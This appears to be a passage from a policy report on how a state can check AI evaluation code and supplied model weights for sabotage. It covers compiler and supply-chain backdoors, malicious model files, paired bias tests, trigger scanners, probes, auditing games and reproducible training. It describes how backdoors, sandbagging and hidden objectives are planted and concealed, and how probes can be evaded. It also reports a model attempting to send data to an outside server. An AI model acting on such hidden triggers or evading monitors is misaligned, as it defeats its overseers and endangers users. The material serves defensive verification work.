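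The centre's procedure made that last possibility more realistic. It normally sent its findings to the NCSC, the affected companies and Huawei's headquarters at the same time, so that Huawei could fix the flaws. Until the flaws were fixed, a company subject to Chinese law held a list of weaknesses in British networks. The centre could delay telling Huawei about a flaw of national importance, and did so in 2019. Since September 2021, Chinese rules have required companies to report flaws in their products to the industry ministry within two days.

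Years of inspection established that Huawei's software was poorly made and gave British companies enough knowledge to repair or contain many of the faults. The public reports do not describe a backdoor, but they cannot rule one out, partly because of the problems with source code and partly because the products were so large. GCHQ had told the parliamentary committee in 2008 that it was "just impossible" to read over a million lines of code and be sure of finding everything. The centre completed 42 product evaluations in 2019 and had 39 employees by 2020, or roughly one evaluation per employee. Country B could expect a similar workload if it inspected everything a large supplier sent, though a single evaluation framework is much smaller than a telephone network.

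China has asked for similar access to American software. Microsoft has let Chinese officials examine Windows source code since 2003 and opened a centre for this in Beijing in 2016. China does not appear to have published any findings comparable to the British reports, so outsiders can't tell how much its inspectors learned.

### Thompson's compiler

Checking that a program matches its source code still requires trusting the compiler, which translates the source into the program. In his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, explained how a compiler could add a backdoor that appears nowhere in the source code.

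Suppose A changes a compiler so that it adds a secret password whenever it compiles the program that checks passwords. The password program's source shows nothing wrong, but anyone who reads the compiler's source can see the trick. A therefore adds a second trick, which makes the compiler insert both tricks whenever it compiles a new copy of itself. After compiling this version once, A deletes both tricks from the source. B still needs a compiler to compile the clean source, and if B uses A's, the new compiler will contain both tricks.

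Reproducible builds don't protect against a sabotaged compiler, because A and B would both use it and get the same sabotaged program. Thompson, who had built such a compiler, concluded that reading source code could not protect anyone from untrusted code. The programmer Russ Cox published the compiler's code in 2023.

Cruder versions of the attack have happened outside the laboratory. In 2015, developers in China downloaded altered copies of Xcode, Apple's programming tool, from unofficial sites. The altered copies secretly added malicious code to the iPhone apps built with them, including a version of WeChat, even though the developers' own source code was clean.

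### Diverse double-compiling

David A. Wheeler, an American computer scientist, published a practical answer to Thompson in 2005 and a fuller version with a formal proof in 2009. He called it diverse double-compiling. To use it, B needs the suspect compiler, its source code, and a second compiler from a different maker.

1. B compiles the suspect compiler's source with the second compiler. The result is an intermediate compiler. Its bytes differ from those of the suspect compiler, because two makers' compilers translate the same source differently. But it should behave as the source specifies.
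2. B uses the intermediate compiler to compile the same source again, which produces a rebuilt compiler.
3. B compares the rebuilt compiler with the suspect one, bit for bit.

If the suspect compiler has not been sabotaged, it and the intermediate compiler translate code by the same rules, because both come from the same source. They should produce identical programs when they compile that source. The suspect compiler was itself made by compiling that source, so the rebuilt compiler should match it exactly. If the suspect compiler contains Thompson's trick, the rebuilt compiler will lack the trick and the two will not match.

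The method rests on several assumptions. The suspect compiler must have been able to build itself from the source, which B can check by having it do so again. The source must always compile to the same result, and the second compiler must be able to compile it. The second compiler may be slow or buggy, or even contain a different backdoor, as long as nothing in it corrupts this compilation. The computers B uses for the test must also be free of sabotage that would affect the result.

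Wheeler showed that the method works on real software. He used an Intel compiler to check GCC, the free compiler used to build much Linux software, and the results matched. He also tested a Lisp compiler that contained Thompson's trick, and the comparison exposed it. In an earlier test on a small C compiler, ordinary bugs prevented a match until he tracked them down, so a failed comparison is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove sabotage.

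A could defeat the method by sabotaging both compilers, but B can choose the second one without telling A, and can repeat the test with a third. A successful test shows only that the compiler corresponds to its source, so someone still has to read that source for sabotage. B should worry about Thompson's attack mainly if A supplies a compiler or a ready-made build environment along with the evaluation code. B can avoid much of that risk by getting the same version of the compiler from somebody else.

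### XZ Utils and the value of open code

Open-source advocates often argue that public code is safer because anyone can check it. In 2024, XZ Utils, a free data-compression package that many Linux systems use, severely tested this claim.

Someone using the name Jia Tan began sending improvements to the project in 2021. Its maintainer, Lasse Collin, was unpaid. Other accounts, which may have belonged to the same people, complained that he was slow and pressed him to share control. Jia Tan gradually gained his trust and by 2023 was publishing new versions. The version released on 24 February 2024 contained a backdoor.

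The attacker had split the XZ Utils backdoor between two places. Most of the harmful code was in compressed files that looked like samples for testing the software. The release package also contained a script that extracted this code and inserted it into the finished program. That script was not in the public repository, where reviewers normally read the source. On some Linux systems, the SSH server, which lets administrators log in remotely, loaded part of XZ Utils. On those systems, the backdoor would let anyone with a particular secret key run commands without logging in. Nobody without the key could have activated it by trying different inputs.

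Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the backdoor by chance. While measuring a database's performance, he noticed that SSH logins were taking about half a second longer than usual. He also remembered some odd error messages from earlier tests. After tracing the delay to XZ Utils, he published his findings on 29 March, less than five weeks after the first backdoored release. The affected versions had reached test editions of Debian and Fedora, but not yet most of the systems that businesses use. Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was, though the patience and skill involved led many to suspect a government.

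The case shows that public code helps once somebody is suspicious, because Freund could examine the software without asking permission. But it is poor evidence that having many readers will expose a backdoor, since his discovery depended on a small delay that a more careful attacker might have avoided.

The XZ Utils backdoor also shows a gap in country B's procedure. If A and B had both built XZ Utils from the release package, their hashes could have matched and both programs would have contained the backdoor. Reading the repository would not have revealed the script, because it was only in the release package. B would have had to compare the package with the repository and demand an explanation for every difference. Release packages often contain extra files generated by build tools, which is why the script attracted no attention.

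The sample files are an even more worrying precedent for AI, because evaluation code comes with datasets, images and recorded model answers that reviewers rarely open, and any of them could hold hidden code. B's engineers should check what the program does with each file, and be suspicious of any build step that extracts something from test data and runs it.

A tool could be sabotaged without A's involvement. The XZ Utils backdoor was in a package that other software depended on, and a similar backdoor could enter Inspect through one of its packages without anyone in the British government knowing.

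### Model files that run code

Evaluation code often loads a model, such as a guard classifier or a judge, from a file that could contain malware. PyTorch, a widely used programming library for AI, traditionally saved models with a Python tool called pickle. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved data, and these can include a command to run any program on the computer. Opening the model may therefore start an attacker's program before the model has produced any output.

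Researchers have found such files in public collections. In early 2024 the security company JFrog reported about 100 harmful models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. One of them opened a connection that would give an outsider control of the user's machine. JFrog thought some of the files might be researchers' experiments. Scanning for suspicious instructions helps, but in 2025 another company, ReversingLabs, described two models that had got past Hugging Face's scanner. Their files were deliberately broken partway through, so the scanner could not process them properly, but pickle carried out the harmful instructions at the beginning before it reached the error. PyTorch has since changed its default settings to refuse most such instructions.

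SafeTensors, a format from Hugging Face, avoids the problem because it has no place for instructions. The file begins with an index that gives the name, shape and position of each block of weights, and the rest is numbers. A program that loads it only needs to copy the numbers into memory. If A offers a pickle file, B can convert it on an isolated machine and then wipe the machine, but any backdoor in the weights would survive the conversion.

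A model in SafeTensors format may still come with other files that contain runnable code. Some models need their own Python code, which the Transformers library runs only if the user switches on an option to trust it. Many also have a chat template, a short script that arranges a conversation into the text the model receives. A saboteur could use the template to add a hidden instruction whenever a user mentions a certain subject. Testers might mistake the result for a backdoor in the weights, but the sabotage would be in plain text, and B's engineers could find it in an afternoon.

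### Judges and missing questions

Some scorers pass each answer to a judge model for grading. By reading the scorer, B can learn which judge it uses, what instructions it gives the judge, and how it turns the reply into a score. Reviewers should notice that Inspect's standard scorer of this type has the model under test grade its own answers unless the user chooses another judge. The code also has to handle judge replies that contain no clear grade. Counting those answers as wrong is sensible in an exam, but in a test of dangerous skills it makes the model look safer than it is.

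Reading the code can't reveal how the judge will grade, because that depends on its weights. B's best protection is to use its own judge. Inspect can grade saved answers again without repeating the whole test, so B could have both judges grade 2,000 saved answers and have people examine the disagreements. Agreement would not rule out a trigger that didn't appear in the sample, so B should keep using its own judge afterwards.

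The tasks in a test may be the hardest part to check. Suppose A supplies 300 tasks that measure a model's ability to hack computers. The code and answer keys have no errors and every task is fair, but none involves the control systems of power stations. A model that is mediocre at ordinary hacking and excellent at attacking power stations would get a reassuring score. B's engineers could read the whole package and find nothing wrong.

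Specialists are more likely than programmers to notice the gap. They should write their own list of the dangers they want to test for before they look at A's tasks, then count how many tasks cover each one. They can fill the gaps with tasks that A never sees. The list will still omit any danger that A has discovered in its own models and nobody in B has thought of.

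## Testing supplied weights for hidden behaviour

Nobody can read A's weights the way B's engineers can read A's evaluation code, so B has to run the model and study its behaviour. A good first step is a paired test, which gives the model the same task many times and changes only the stated user. If the model writes worse code for B's navy than for a football club, B has found a problem, even if nobody can explain how the weights produce it.

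Three companies published paired tests of Chinese coding models between November 2025 and October 2026. All three found less secure code for some users or causes that Beijing opposes, but their evidence is weaker than their headlines suggest.

### CrowdStrike and DeepSeek-R1

*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the American security company CrowdStrike, describes a test of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with 671 billion weights. CrowdStrike used the raw model so that filters on DeepSeek's own service could not affect the answers. Its researchers wrote 50 programming tasks and told the model who the code was for, with phrases such as "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". They ran each task five times with each of 121 versions of this instruction, which made 30,250 requests per model.

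Another language model graded the security of every answer from 1 to 5. A person graded 85 of the answers as a check, and the grading model was 91 percent accurate at identifying vulnerable code.

DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code 19 percent of the time when the request had no added phrase. This rose to 27.2 percent when the request said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. Mentioning Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a religious movement that China bans, also made the code significantly less secure. The model refused 45 percent of the Falun Gong requests, sometimes after writing a detailed plan for the program in its reasoning.

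The Tibet result could be due to chance. Each phrase produced only 250 answers. If the 19 percent also comes from 250 answers, a gap this wide between it and the Tibet figure would arise by chance about 3 times in 100. CrowdStrike tried some 120 phrases, so three or four such gaps could appear even if the phrases had no effect. Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, also objects that the figure comes from one very specific scenario and may be cherry-picked. Chance would not explain why the bad results cluster around subjects that are sensitive in China, but CrowdStrike published the list of phrases without a score for each, so readers cannot check the clustering.

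*Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, a post by gersonkroiz, describes one failed attempt to repeat the result. In a research training programme, gersonkroiz and Aditya Singh tried two of CrowdStrike's triggers and a control on 20 tasks, five times each, and gersonkroiz reports no noticeable difference. But a test with 100 answers per trigger would detect a gap of CrowdStrike's size only about three times in ten. In one of their experiments, the judge also rated 85 percent of the ordinary answers vulnerable, so a trigger could not have raised the rate much. The two researchers had no security background and pointed out that CrowdStrike had left out many details of its method. Their result is therefore little evidence about whether the effect is real, though it does show how hard the published account is to check.

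### Booz Allen's five models

Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* (2026) used a similar design to compare four Chinese models with Claude Opus 4.6. Vulnerabilities in Qwen3-Coder's code rose by 130 percent when the code was for a US government agency, by far the largest change. The scores of DeepSeek V4-Pro and MiniMax M2.5 also rose, one by 20 percent and the other by 5. Kimi K2.5's score stayed level, and Claude's fell by 18 percent.

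The technical appendix gives reason to doubt these figures. Booz Allen made 3,389 test runs but scored only 1,016 for vulnerabilities, because the models refused so many requests. If spread evenly, that is seven or eight programs for each combination of model and trigger phrase. Key tests had up to 15 repetitions, but the appendix gives no margins of error or significance tests. A rise of 5 percent could easily be due to chance, so the claim that three of the four Chinese models write worse code for the US government may be true of only one or two.

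The refusals are better evidence of political training. Booz Allen asked the models for tools that US agencies might use against China, and for similar tools aimed at Russia. According to the appendix, the Chinese models refused the requests about China and accepted those about Russia "in all cases". That is hard to reconcile with the average refusal rates Help Net Security reports: 8 percent for DeepSeek, 32 for Kimi, 54 for Qwen and 80 for MiniMax, against 2 for Claude. But even the lower rates suggest that the models have learned Chinese political restrictions.

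Kimi is therefore hard to explain with any simple theory. It has evidently learned the restrictions, and its maker is subject to the same government as Alibaba, yet its code was no worse for American officials, so political training does not have to make a model's code worse.

Claude wrote safer code for the US government than for an unnamed user. This result deserves the same suspicion as Qwen's, because both models treated users differently according to who they were. Booz Allen included a Chinese government agency among its 27 triggers but did not publish Claude's score for it, which an official in Beijing would want to see before using Claude.

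Booz Allen, which sells AI evaluation services and works for the US government, recommends banning the Chinese models from government systems and critical infrastructure.

### Hirundo's test of Qwen3-Coder

Hirundo, a company that evaluates and modifies open-weight models, ran the most careful of the three tests. It had a small version of Qwen3-Coder repeatedly write the same web service, changing only the named customer. The service let users sign up, log in and store a secret (Luria, 2026, *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries. We Fixed It*).

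Hirundo ran each program and attacked it with BaxBench, a public set of tests from ETH Zurich and the company LogicStar, rather than asking another model to judge the code. It counted a program as hackable if at least one attack succeeded. The attacks broke into 1,144 of 1,840 programs, while a standard code scanner flagged only 2, according to Antipov (2026), in *Скрытый коммунизм в строках кода или обычная криворукость?*. In the main comparison, the model wrote 190 programs for a US defence contractor and 190 for a Chinese one.

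Hirundo then altered the weights to remove what it calls the model's alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, and repeated the tests. Antipov says the company made this change without using programming tasks or customer descriptions from the experiment.

| Comparison | Original model | After Hirundo's change |
|---|---|---|
| Hackable programs, US contractor and Chinese contractor | 70% and 59% | 56% and 55% |
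| Programs that leak secrets, Hong Kong democracy group and neutral customer | 47% and 37% | 26% and 30% |
| Hackable programs when the prompt asks for secure code, US contractor and neutral customer | 74% and 59% | 49% and 48% |

Luria writes that this proves the weakness is in the weights and that Hirundo has fixed it. There was already little doubt that the weights were responsible, since CrowdStrike had also tested a raw model. The fix is less certain because, with 190 programs per group, the new result of 56 and 55 percent is compatible with a true gap anywhere from 11 points against the American contractor to 9 points in its favour. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026) adds that the altered model still had one significant gap between the American contractor and the neutral customer in another comparison.

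A rough calculation from the published percentages also suggests that each of the original gaps would arise by chance about twice in 100 tries. That meets the usual 5 percent standard for statistical significance, but probably not the stricter one that many statisticians apply when a study reports three comparisons. Hirundo chose this task because it showed the clearest gap of the 11 tasks in a small trial, so the result can't be generalised to all programming. Nobody outside the company appears to have replicated it by 1 November.

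### Why the tests do not show intent

Luria describes the earlier findings of CrowdStrike and Booz Allen as "early evidence of backdoors", but neither company claimed that. CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained its model to write insecure code. It suggests the insecure code may be a side effect called emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow subject changes a model's behaviour on unrelated ones. A model that has learned to treat Falun Gong as bad may respond badly in other ways when the name appears, including by writing poor code.

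A case in Booz Allen's appendix suggests how this might happen. In its written reasoning on an air-defence task, MiniMax quoted a rule against military work, but it then wrote the code anyway, with six references to software that did not exist. One example proves little, but this one looks more like a partial refusal than a planned attack.

The size of the effects also fits poorly with deliberate sabotage. In Hirundo's test, 59 percent of the programs for the Chinese defence contractor were hackable too. A Chinese agency that wanted to weaken American software would be unlikely to choose a method that raised the failure rate by only 11 points and left its own contractors with flaws that any criminal could exploit.

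A trigger with no innocent explanation would be stronger evidence of intent. If a random string of 20 characters made a model download a program from a particular address, Chinese internet data could not explain it. Training records showing who added the examples that taught the behaviour would be even stronger evidence. Until B has such evidence, it can treat the model as unsuitable for sensitive code without accusing A of anything.

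### How many tests are enough

A paired test needs many more programs than most testers expect. A common standard is an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5 percent risk of reporting one that doesn't exist. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares of vulnerable programs in two groups of equal size, the number of programs needed in each group is about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

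To tell 70 percent from 59 percent, B needs 7.85 × 0.452 ÷ 0.0121, or about 290, programs per group, where 7.85 follows from the two chosen error rates. With 190 per group, Hirundo had roughly a 60 percent chance of detecting such a gap. Telling 64 percent from 59 percent would take nearly 1,500 per group. B should also fix the number of programs and the comparisons before it starts, because a tester who tries enough pairs of customers will eventually find one that differs by chance.

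Safety failures that should never happen require a different calculation. If a model fails at rate p, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 5 percent when p is 3/n. After 300,000 independent trials without a failure, B can be 95 percent confident that the true failure rate on inputs like those tested is below 1 in 100,000.

An incident in October 2026 shows why B might need that many. The Canadian AI company Cohere, a competitor of Alibaba, asked Qwen3.8-Flash-Next to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads. The model instead tried to send a short test string to an Alibaba storage server in Beijing, but Cohere's isolated test environment blocked it. IBTimes UK's *Alibaba AI Model Secretly Tried To Send Data To Beijing Server* reports that such attempts occurred in fewer than 1 in 100,000 actions. A test of 10,000 actions would have at least a 90% chance of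 missing behaviour that rare, yet there could be up to 100 attempts a week in a service that runs 10 million actions in that time.

Outside researchers suspected that the model had picked up the behaviour in training. The Indian Express' *Alibaba's AI model tried to 'secretly' reach China server* explains that if Alibaba's practice exercises routinely stored files on its own servers, the model could have learned to save files there by default. Cohere could not tell whether the behaviour was deliberate. Unlike most accusers, it published its records so that other developers could try to reproduce the attempt.

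Neither calculation helps with a trigger that B never tries. If A picks the trigger at random from 2⁴⁰ possibilities, a million guesses by B cover about a millionth of them.

### Reconstructing the trigger

If B has the weights, it can do better than guess whether a model has hidden behaviour. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), a paper by Microsoft researchers, describes a scanner that tries to extract the trigger for such behaviour from the model itself. The scanner relies on language models' tendency to memorise unusual training examples, including poisoned ones.

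The scanner gives the model only the markers that normally open a conversation and lets it continue in many different ways. Some of the resulting text repeats training data. The scanner collects recurring fragments and adds each one to ordinary requests to see how the model responds.

A real trigger tends to leave two signs in a backdoored model. First, the model's attention, the mechanism that links each word to earlier words, links the parts of the trigger strongly to one another and only weakly to the rest of the request. Second, the model's choice of next word becomes much less varied, because the trigger pushes it towards one planned reply. The scanner ranks the fragments by these signs and reports those that change the model's behaviour.

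The researchers tested models with up to 14 billion weights. The scanner identified 36 of 41 models (88 percent) with a backdoor that produced a fixed reply, and it raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20 percent. The scanner also recovered working triggers for most of the handful of models trained to write vulnerable code.

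B would need the weights, but not the training data or any idea of what the backdoor does. The method assumes that the model has memorised a fairly fixed trigger phrase. It works best when the hidden behaviour is a fixed reply, and less well when the reply can take many forms, as insecure code can. A backdoor that reacted to a subject, or to the type of organisation using the model, might leave no phrase to recover. The digital-signature backdoors in the undetectability theorem would also leave none, because every triggered input is different.

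### Probes on internal activations

Testers can use a probe to check for signs of hidden behaviour while a model is running. As the model processes a request, it produces long lists of intermediate numbers called activations. A probe is a simple formula that combines some of these into a score, as a doctor might combine several blood measurements into one measure of risk.

In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), Anthropic researchers used activations to detect when the backdoored models from "Sleeper Agents" had been triggered. They recorded a model's activations as it answered yes, and then no, to a question such as whether it was doing something dangerous. The difference gave them a direction, and their probe scored each new request by how far the model's activations lay along it. They did not need to know the trigger or the hidden behaviour. When a randomly chosen triggered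 request was compared with a randomly chosen ordinary one, the probe scored the triggered one higher more than 99 percent of the time.

B cannot tell from that measure how many false alarms to expect. A later study by Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, does report a false-alarm rate, though for a probe that detects deceptive answers, not backdoors. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), the researchers set the probe to raise a false alarm on 1 percent of ordinary conversations, and it caught between 95 and 99 percent of the deceptive answers in their tests. At that rate, a million requests a day would still leave B with 10,000 false alarms to investigate each day.

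Probes need access to the running model's activations, so B can use them on weights it has downloaded but not on a service that A runs. They also react only when a trigger is present. A probe would therefore be of little use in an acceptance test that never included the trigger, but it could be valuable later as a monitor, because it might detect the backdoor the first time it is used.

The strong results may also depend on how the researchers built the backdoors, since they did not try to hide the signal from a probe. Anthropic's team warned that models that became deceptive in other ways might differ internally. In *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (2024), Bailey and colleagues attacked probes that detect harmful requests. They could often cut the share of these requests that a probe caught from 100 percent to zero while 90 percent of their attacks still worked.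 They mainly changed the inputs, but a hostile supplier can also change the weights.

### Blind auditing exercises

Interpretability researchers try to explain what a model's internal numbers represent. One common tool, the sparse autoencoder, is a second network that breaks the model's activations into many features, some of which correspond to recognisable ideas such as a city or a programming error. Training one requires the model's weights and a large amount of text. An auditor can then look for features that seem out of place. For example, a feature for flattering a grader might be active while the model is giving medical advice.

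Hidden behaviours have no general detection rate, because so much depends on the auditor. The best evidence comes from exercises in which one group plants a behaviour and others try to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to score highly with the reward models used in its training, even when this made its answers worse. They invented a list of reward-model biases, such as higher scores for recipes containing chocolate, and trained the model to exploit them and conceal this aim.

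Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three teams had the weights and the training data, and all three found the hidden objective. Between them they used sparse autoencoders, tricky questions and searches of the data. The fourth team could only send the model requests and did not find the objective.

The exercise is encouraging about what skilled auditors can do, but country B would probably be in a worse position than they were. The winning teams could search the training data, which a supplier of aligned weights may withhold. They also knew that something was wrong, while B would have to decide when to stop looking without knowing whether there was anything to find. The hidden objective affected many ordinary answers, and sabotage that appeared only after a secret trigger could be harder to detect.

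*AuditBench* (2026), also from Anthropic researchers and their collaborators, extends this approach to 56 models. The researchers planted 14 kinds of behaviour, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country, and trained the models to deny them. An AI agent then investigated the models using different sets of tools. The most useful tools used another model to write a wide range of prompts for the suspect model. Tools for examining the model's internals sometimes helped, but several that worked well on their own did little to help the agent.

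The training method greatly affected how easily testers could detect the hidden behaviour. Models trained on documents describing the behaviour were easier to expose than models trained on demonstrations of it, and extra training against confession made detection harder still. A hostile supplier could read these results and choose a method that makes detection harder.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a team led by the UK AI Security Institute had one group train some of five models to underperform deliberately in certain conditions and try to hide this from investigators. The investigators could not reliably tell these models from the normal ones. Tests of the answers alone failed because the altered models convincingly imitated weaker ones, and probes that at first seemed promising produced false alarms. This exercise is probably the closest of these to country B's problem.

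### What TrojAI learned

The largest effort to detect backdoors was TrojAI, a programme launched in 2019 by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. Research teams built automatic detectors, and the government's evaluators ran them on hidden collections of clean and backdoored models. The programme started with image classifiers and later included language models. IARPA published the programme's final report in 2026.

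Weight analysis, one of the two main approaches the report describes, looks for statistical differences between the weights of clean and backdoored models. It can be fast and accurate, but the detector has to learn from many examples of both kinds, preferably built in the same way as the suspect model. This is practical for small image classifiers, but few governments could afford to train hundreds of large language models to build a detector.

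Trigger inversion starts from a bad behaviour and searches for a small change to the input that reliably causes it. The search requires the weights and some idea of what the bad behaviour would be. It also finds what the report calls natural trojans, inputs that make a clean model misbehave as if someone had planted a backdoor. These raise the false-alarm rate and complicate any accusation. If B found a phrase that made A's model approve dangerous requests, A could reply, perhaps correctly, that every model has such phrases.

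IARPA's report still lists unsolved problems and recommends further research after several years of work and many rounds of testing. This is a reasonable indication of the state of the field, because IARPA had good teams and knew exactly which of its test models had backdoors.

### What the US government tested

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, examines Chinese models for the US government. Under the AI Action Plan of July 2025, it must assess adversaries' systems for security problems, including "the possibility of backdoors and other malicious behavior".

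CAISI's evaluation of three DeepSeek models that September compared them with American models on ability, cost, security and political censorship. To test security, the evaluators hid malicious instructions in material given to AI agents. DeepSeek was 12 times more susceptible to this kind of hijacking, a result VentureBeat cites. Some hijacked agents sent phishing emails or handed over login details in the simulated environment. When the evaluators used a common method of getting round safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

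These are serious weaknesses, but anyone can exploit them, and the evaluators could find them with ordinary tests. The published evaluation does not describe a search for a secret trigger or a planted function. CAISI's later evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking also concentrated on ability and censorship. Neither evaluation is evidence for or against backdoors in Chinese models.

China could run the same checks on American models whose weights are public, such as Meta's Llama Guard. It cannot run them on Claude, because Anthropic does not release the weights, so a Chinese tester can only study Claude's answers. The tester could not be sure that other customers get the same answers, because US agencies have advised companies to alter the answers they give to users suspected of copying their models.

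### What a clean result means

If B runs 300,000 trials under identities that matter to it, scans the weights with Microsoft's method, and finds nothing, it can conclude that failures on the kinds of input it tried are probably rarer than 1 in 100,000. It also knows that a scanner which catches most backdoors of one type found none in this model, but it still can't rule out a backdoor.

How much a clean scan should lower B's suspicion depends on A. Suppose B thought before the scan that there was a 5 percent chance of a backdoor. For simplicity, assume the scanner never raises a false alarm. The table shows the chance that remains after a clean scan under different assumptions.

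| What B assumes about A | Share of A's possible backdoors the scanner would catch | Chance of a backdoor after a clean scan |
|---|---|---|
| A would use the simple type in Microsoft's tests | 88% | 0.6% |
| A is as likely to use a type the scanner can't see | 44% | 2.9% |
| A ran the same scanner first and delivered only a model that passed | 0% | 5% |

The last row is the realistic case for a capable state, because the method is public. B can improve its odds by keeping some of its tests secret and measuring how well they work. One group of its engineers could plant several types of backdoor in copies of A's model while another group tried to find them. The share they found would give B a detection rate for its own methods on the model it plans to use, which is more useful than a figure from someone else's experiment.

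A clean result also applies only to the exact model B tested. In *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024), Egashira and colleagues at ETH Zurich built models that behaved normally at full precision but wrote insecure code once the user compressed them to run on cheaper hardware. Rounding the weights, which engineers regard as routine, triggered the hidden behaviour. B should therefore test the compressed version it will use, and repeat the tests whenever it changes the weights.

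## Repeating the training run

If A releases its training data and code as well as the weights, B can test the model and also check how A made it, by repeating the training and comparing the results.

If the two sets of weights match exactly, A's declared data, code and settings produce the supplied model. That rules out undeclared steps that a hostile supplier could otherwise easily add, such as a last round of training on poisoned examples or an edit to the finished weights.

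A match shows that A trained on the declared materials, but not that they are harmless. If A's training text contains 250 poisoned documents, B's copy will learn the same backdoor as A's model, so B still has to search the text.

A could also put the sabotage in the training code. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes code that appears to train a model but actually overwrites the weights with finished ones hidden in the data. B's rerun would then match A's model exactly. B's engineers could find this by reading the training code, so they have to review it as carefully as evaluation code.

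B also has to check the random numbers, since a supplier can sometimes plant a backdoor by tampering with them. Developers use these numbers to set the starting weights and shuffle the data, and usually generate them all from one short number called a seed. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes a way for a developer to commit to a seed before training, so that it can't choose a convenient one afterwards.

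### What A has to release

B needs the training text in its exact order, the code, the settings, the random seed and the version of every software package. It also needs to know which chips A used and how A divided the work among them. Checkpoints let B start partway through, but each must include the optimiser's state, which is the running averages that determine the size of the next adjustment. B needs all this for every stage of training, including the safety training at the end.

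An open-weight release such as Qwen or DeepSeek usually lacks most of these things. Two fully open models provide many more of them. The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, released OLMo 3 in November 2025, with 7 or 32 billion weights. It published about six trillion tokens of pretraining text, the code, checkpoints from each stage, and the data for later instruction training. Apertus, which Swiss public institutions released in September 2025, has 8 or 70 billion weights and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. Its developers published the code, checkpoints and the scripts that prepared the text. B would have to run those scripts on the original public collections. If a collection had changed since, B would get a different model even if nobody had cheated.

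Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) argue in *OPEN-1B* that nobody can exactly repeat the training of models like these, even with the full recipe. They work for Gensyn, which has built software to solve this problem, and they used that software to train their own model.

| | Typical open-weight model | OLMo 3 | Apertus | OPEN-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final weights | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
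| Pretraining text | Usually not | Yes | Mainly as scripts for rebuilding it | Yes |
| Training code | Usually not | Yes | Yes | Yes, though the arithmetic library is proprietary |
| Intermediate checkpoints | Rarely | Yes | Yes | Every 100 steps |
| Exact repetition on different hardware | No | No | No | Yes, for pretraining |

A fully open release is some evidence of honesty even if B never repeats the run, because publishing the data and checkpoints gives every outsider a chance to catch the supplier in a lie. But a saboteur might publish them anyway if it expected nobody to pay for a rerun.

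### Why two honest runs differ

Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round after nearly every operation, so the order of additions can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps four digits. If it adds 0.4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,000.4 down to 1,000, and adding another 0.4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then adds that to 1,000 and rounds 1,000.8 up to 1,001.

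A GPU, the usual chip for training, splits a long sum into many parts and adds them in parallel. The order of the additions depends on the type of chip, the software and the number of GPUs. In some calculations it also depends on which part finishes first, so the same machine can produce two different results from the same inputs.

Donaghy and colleagues list further causes. Some programs multiply and add in a single operation that rounds once, while others round twice. Apple's GPUs treat extremely small numbers as zero, but NVIDIA's normally keep them. Different chips can also generate different random numbers from the same seed, and ordinary data-loading software may change the order of the text when the number of GPUs changes.

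Each error is tiny, but errors can build up because every training step starts from the result of the one before. In *CertiSum*, Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-weight Qwen model on AMD GPUs and separately on NVIDIA GPUs, with the same starting weights and the same text in the same order. They used a 4-bit number format, which makes training cheaper but more sensitive to small numerical differences. With the manufacturers' standard software, the two runs had different training losses, a measure of the model's prediction errors, from the first step onward. On web text, the typical gap over 200 steps was 0.75 percent and the largest was 13 percent.

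If B's weights don't match A's, the difference could be as harmless as a timestamp in a software build, or it could be sabotage. B's engineers can't go through eight billion weights and explain each difference.

B could accept any result close enough to A's. But a tolerance wide enough to allow for ordinary rounding errors might also hide the effect of a few hundred poisoned documents. An exact match would be much better evidence, and several groups have worked on making one possible.

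### What exact repetition costs

Repeating a run is easier on the same equipment. PyTorch has a deterministic mode, but according to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), its guarantee covers only one release on one platform. *DASH* (2026) reports that deterministic training can reduce speed by up to 37.9 percent and offers a method that recovers part of the loss. Developers increasingly accept the slowdown because determinism helps them trace faults. DeepSeek made the training of its V4 model deterministic from end to end, but an outsider could use this to repeat the run only if DeepSeek also released the data.

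A state trying to repeat a rival's training run may not have the same equipment. American export controls restrict China's access to advanced chips, and Chinese developers train some models on Huawei chips, which an American inspector is unlikely to own. The inspector would then need a method that gives the same result on different hardware.

In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), Srivastava, Arora and Boneh achieved this across three types of NVIDIA GPU. In their method, the developer calculates with more digits than the model needs, rounds the results, and records some of the rounding decisions so that an auditor with a different GPU can round the same way. Their largest model was a version of GPT-2 with 117 million weights.

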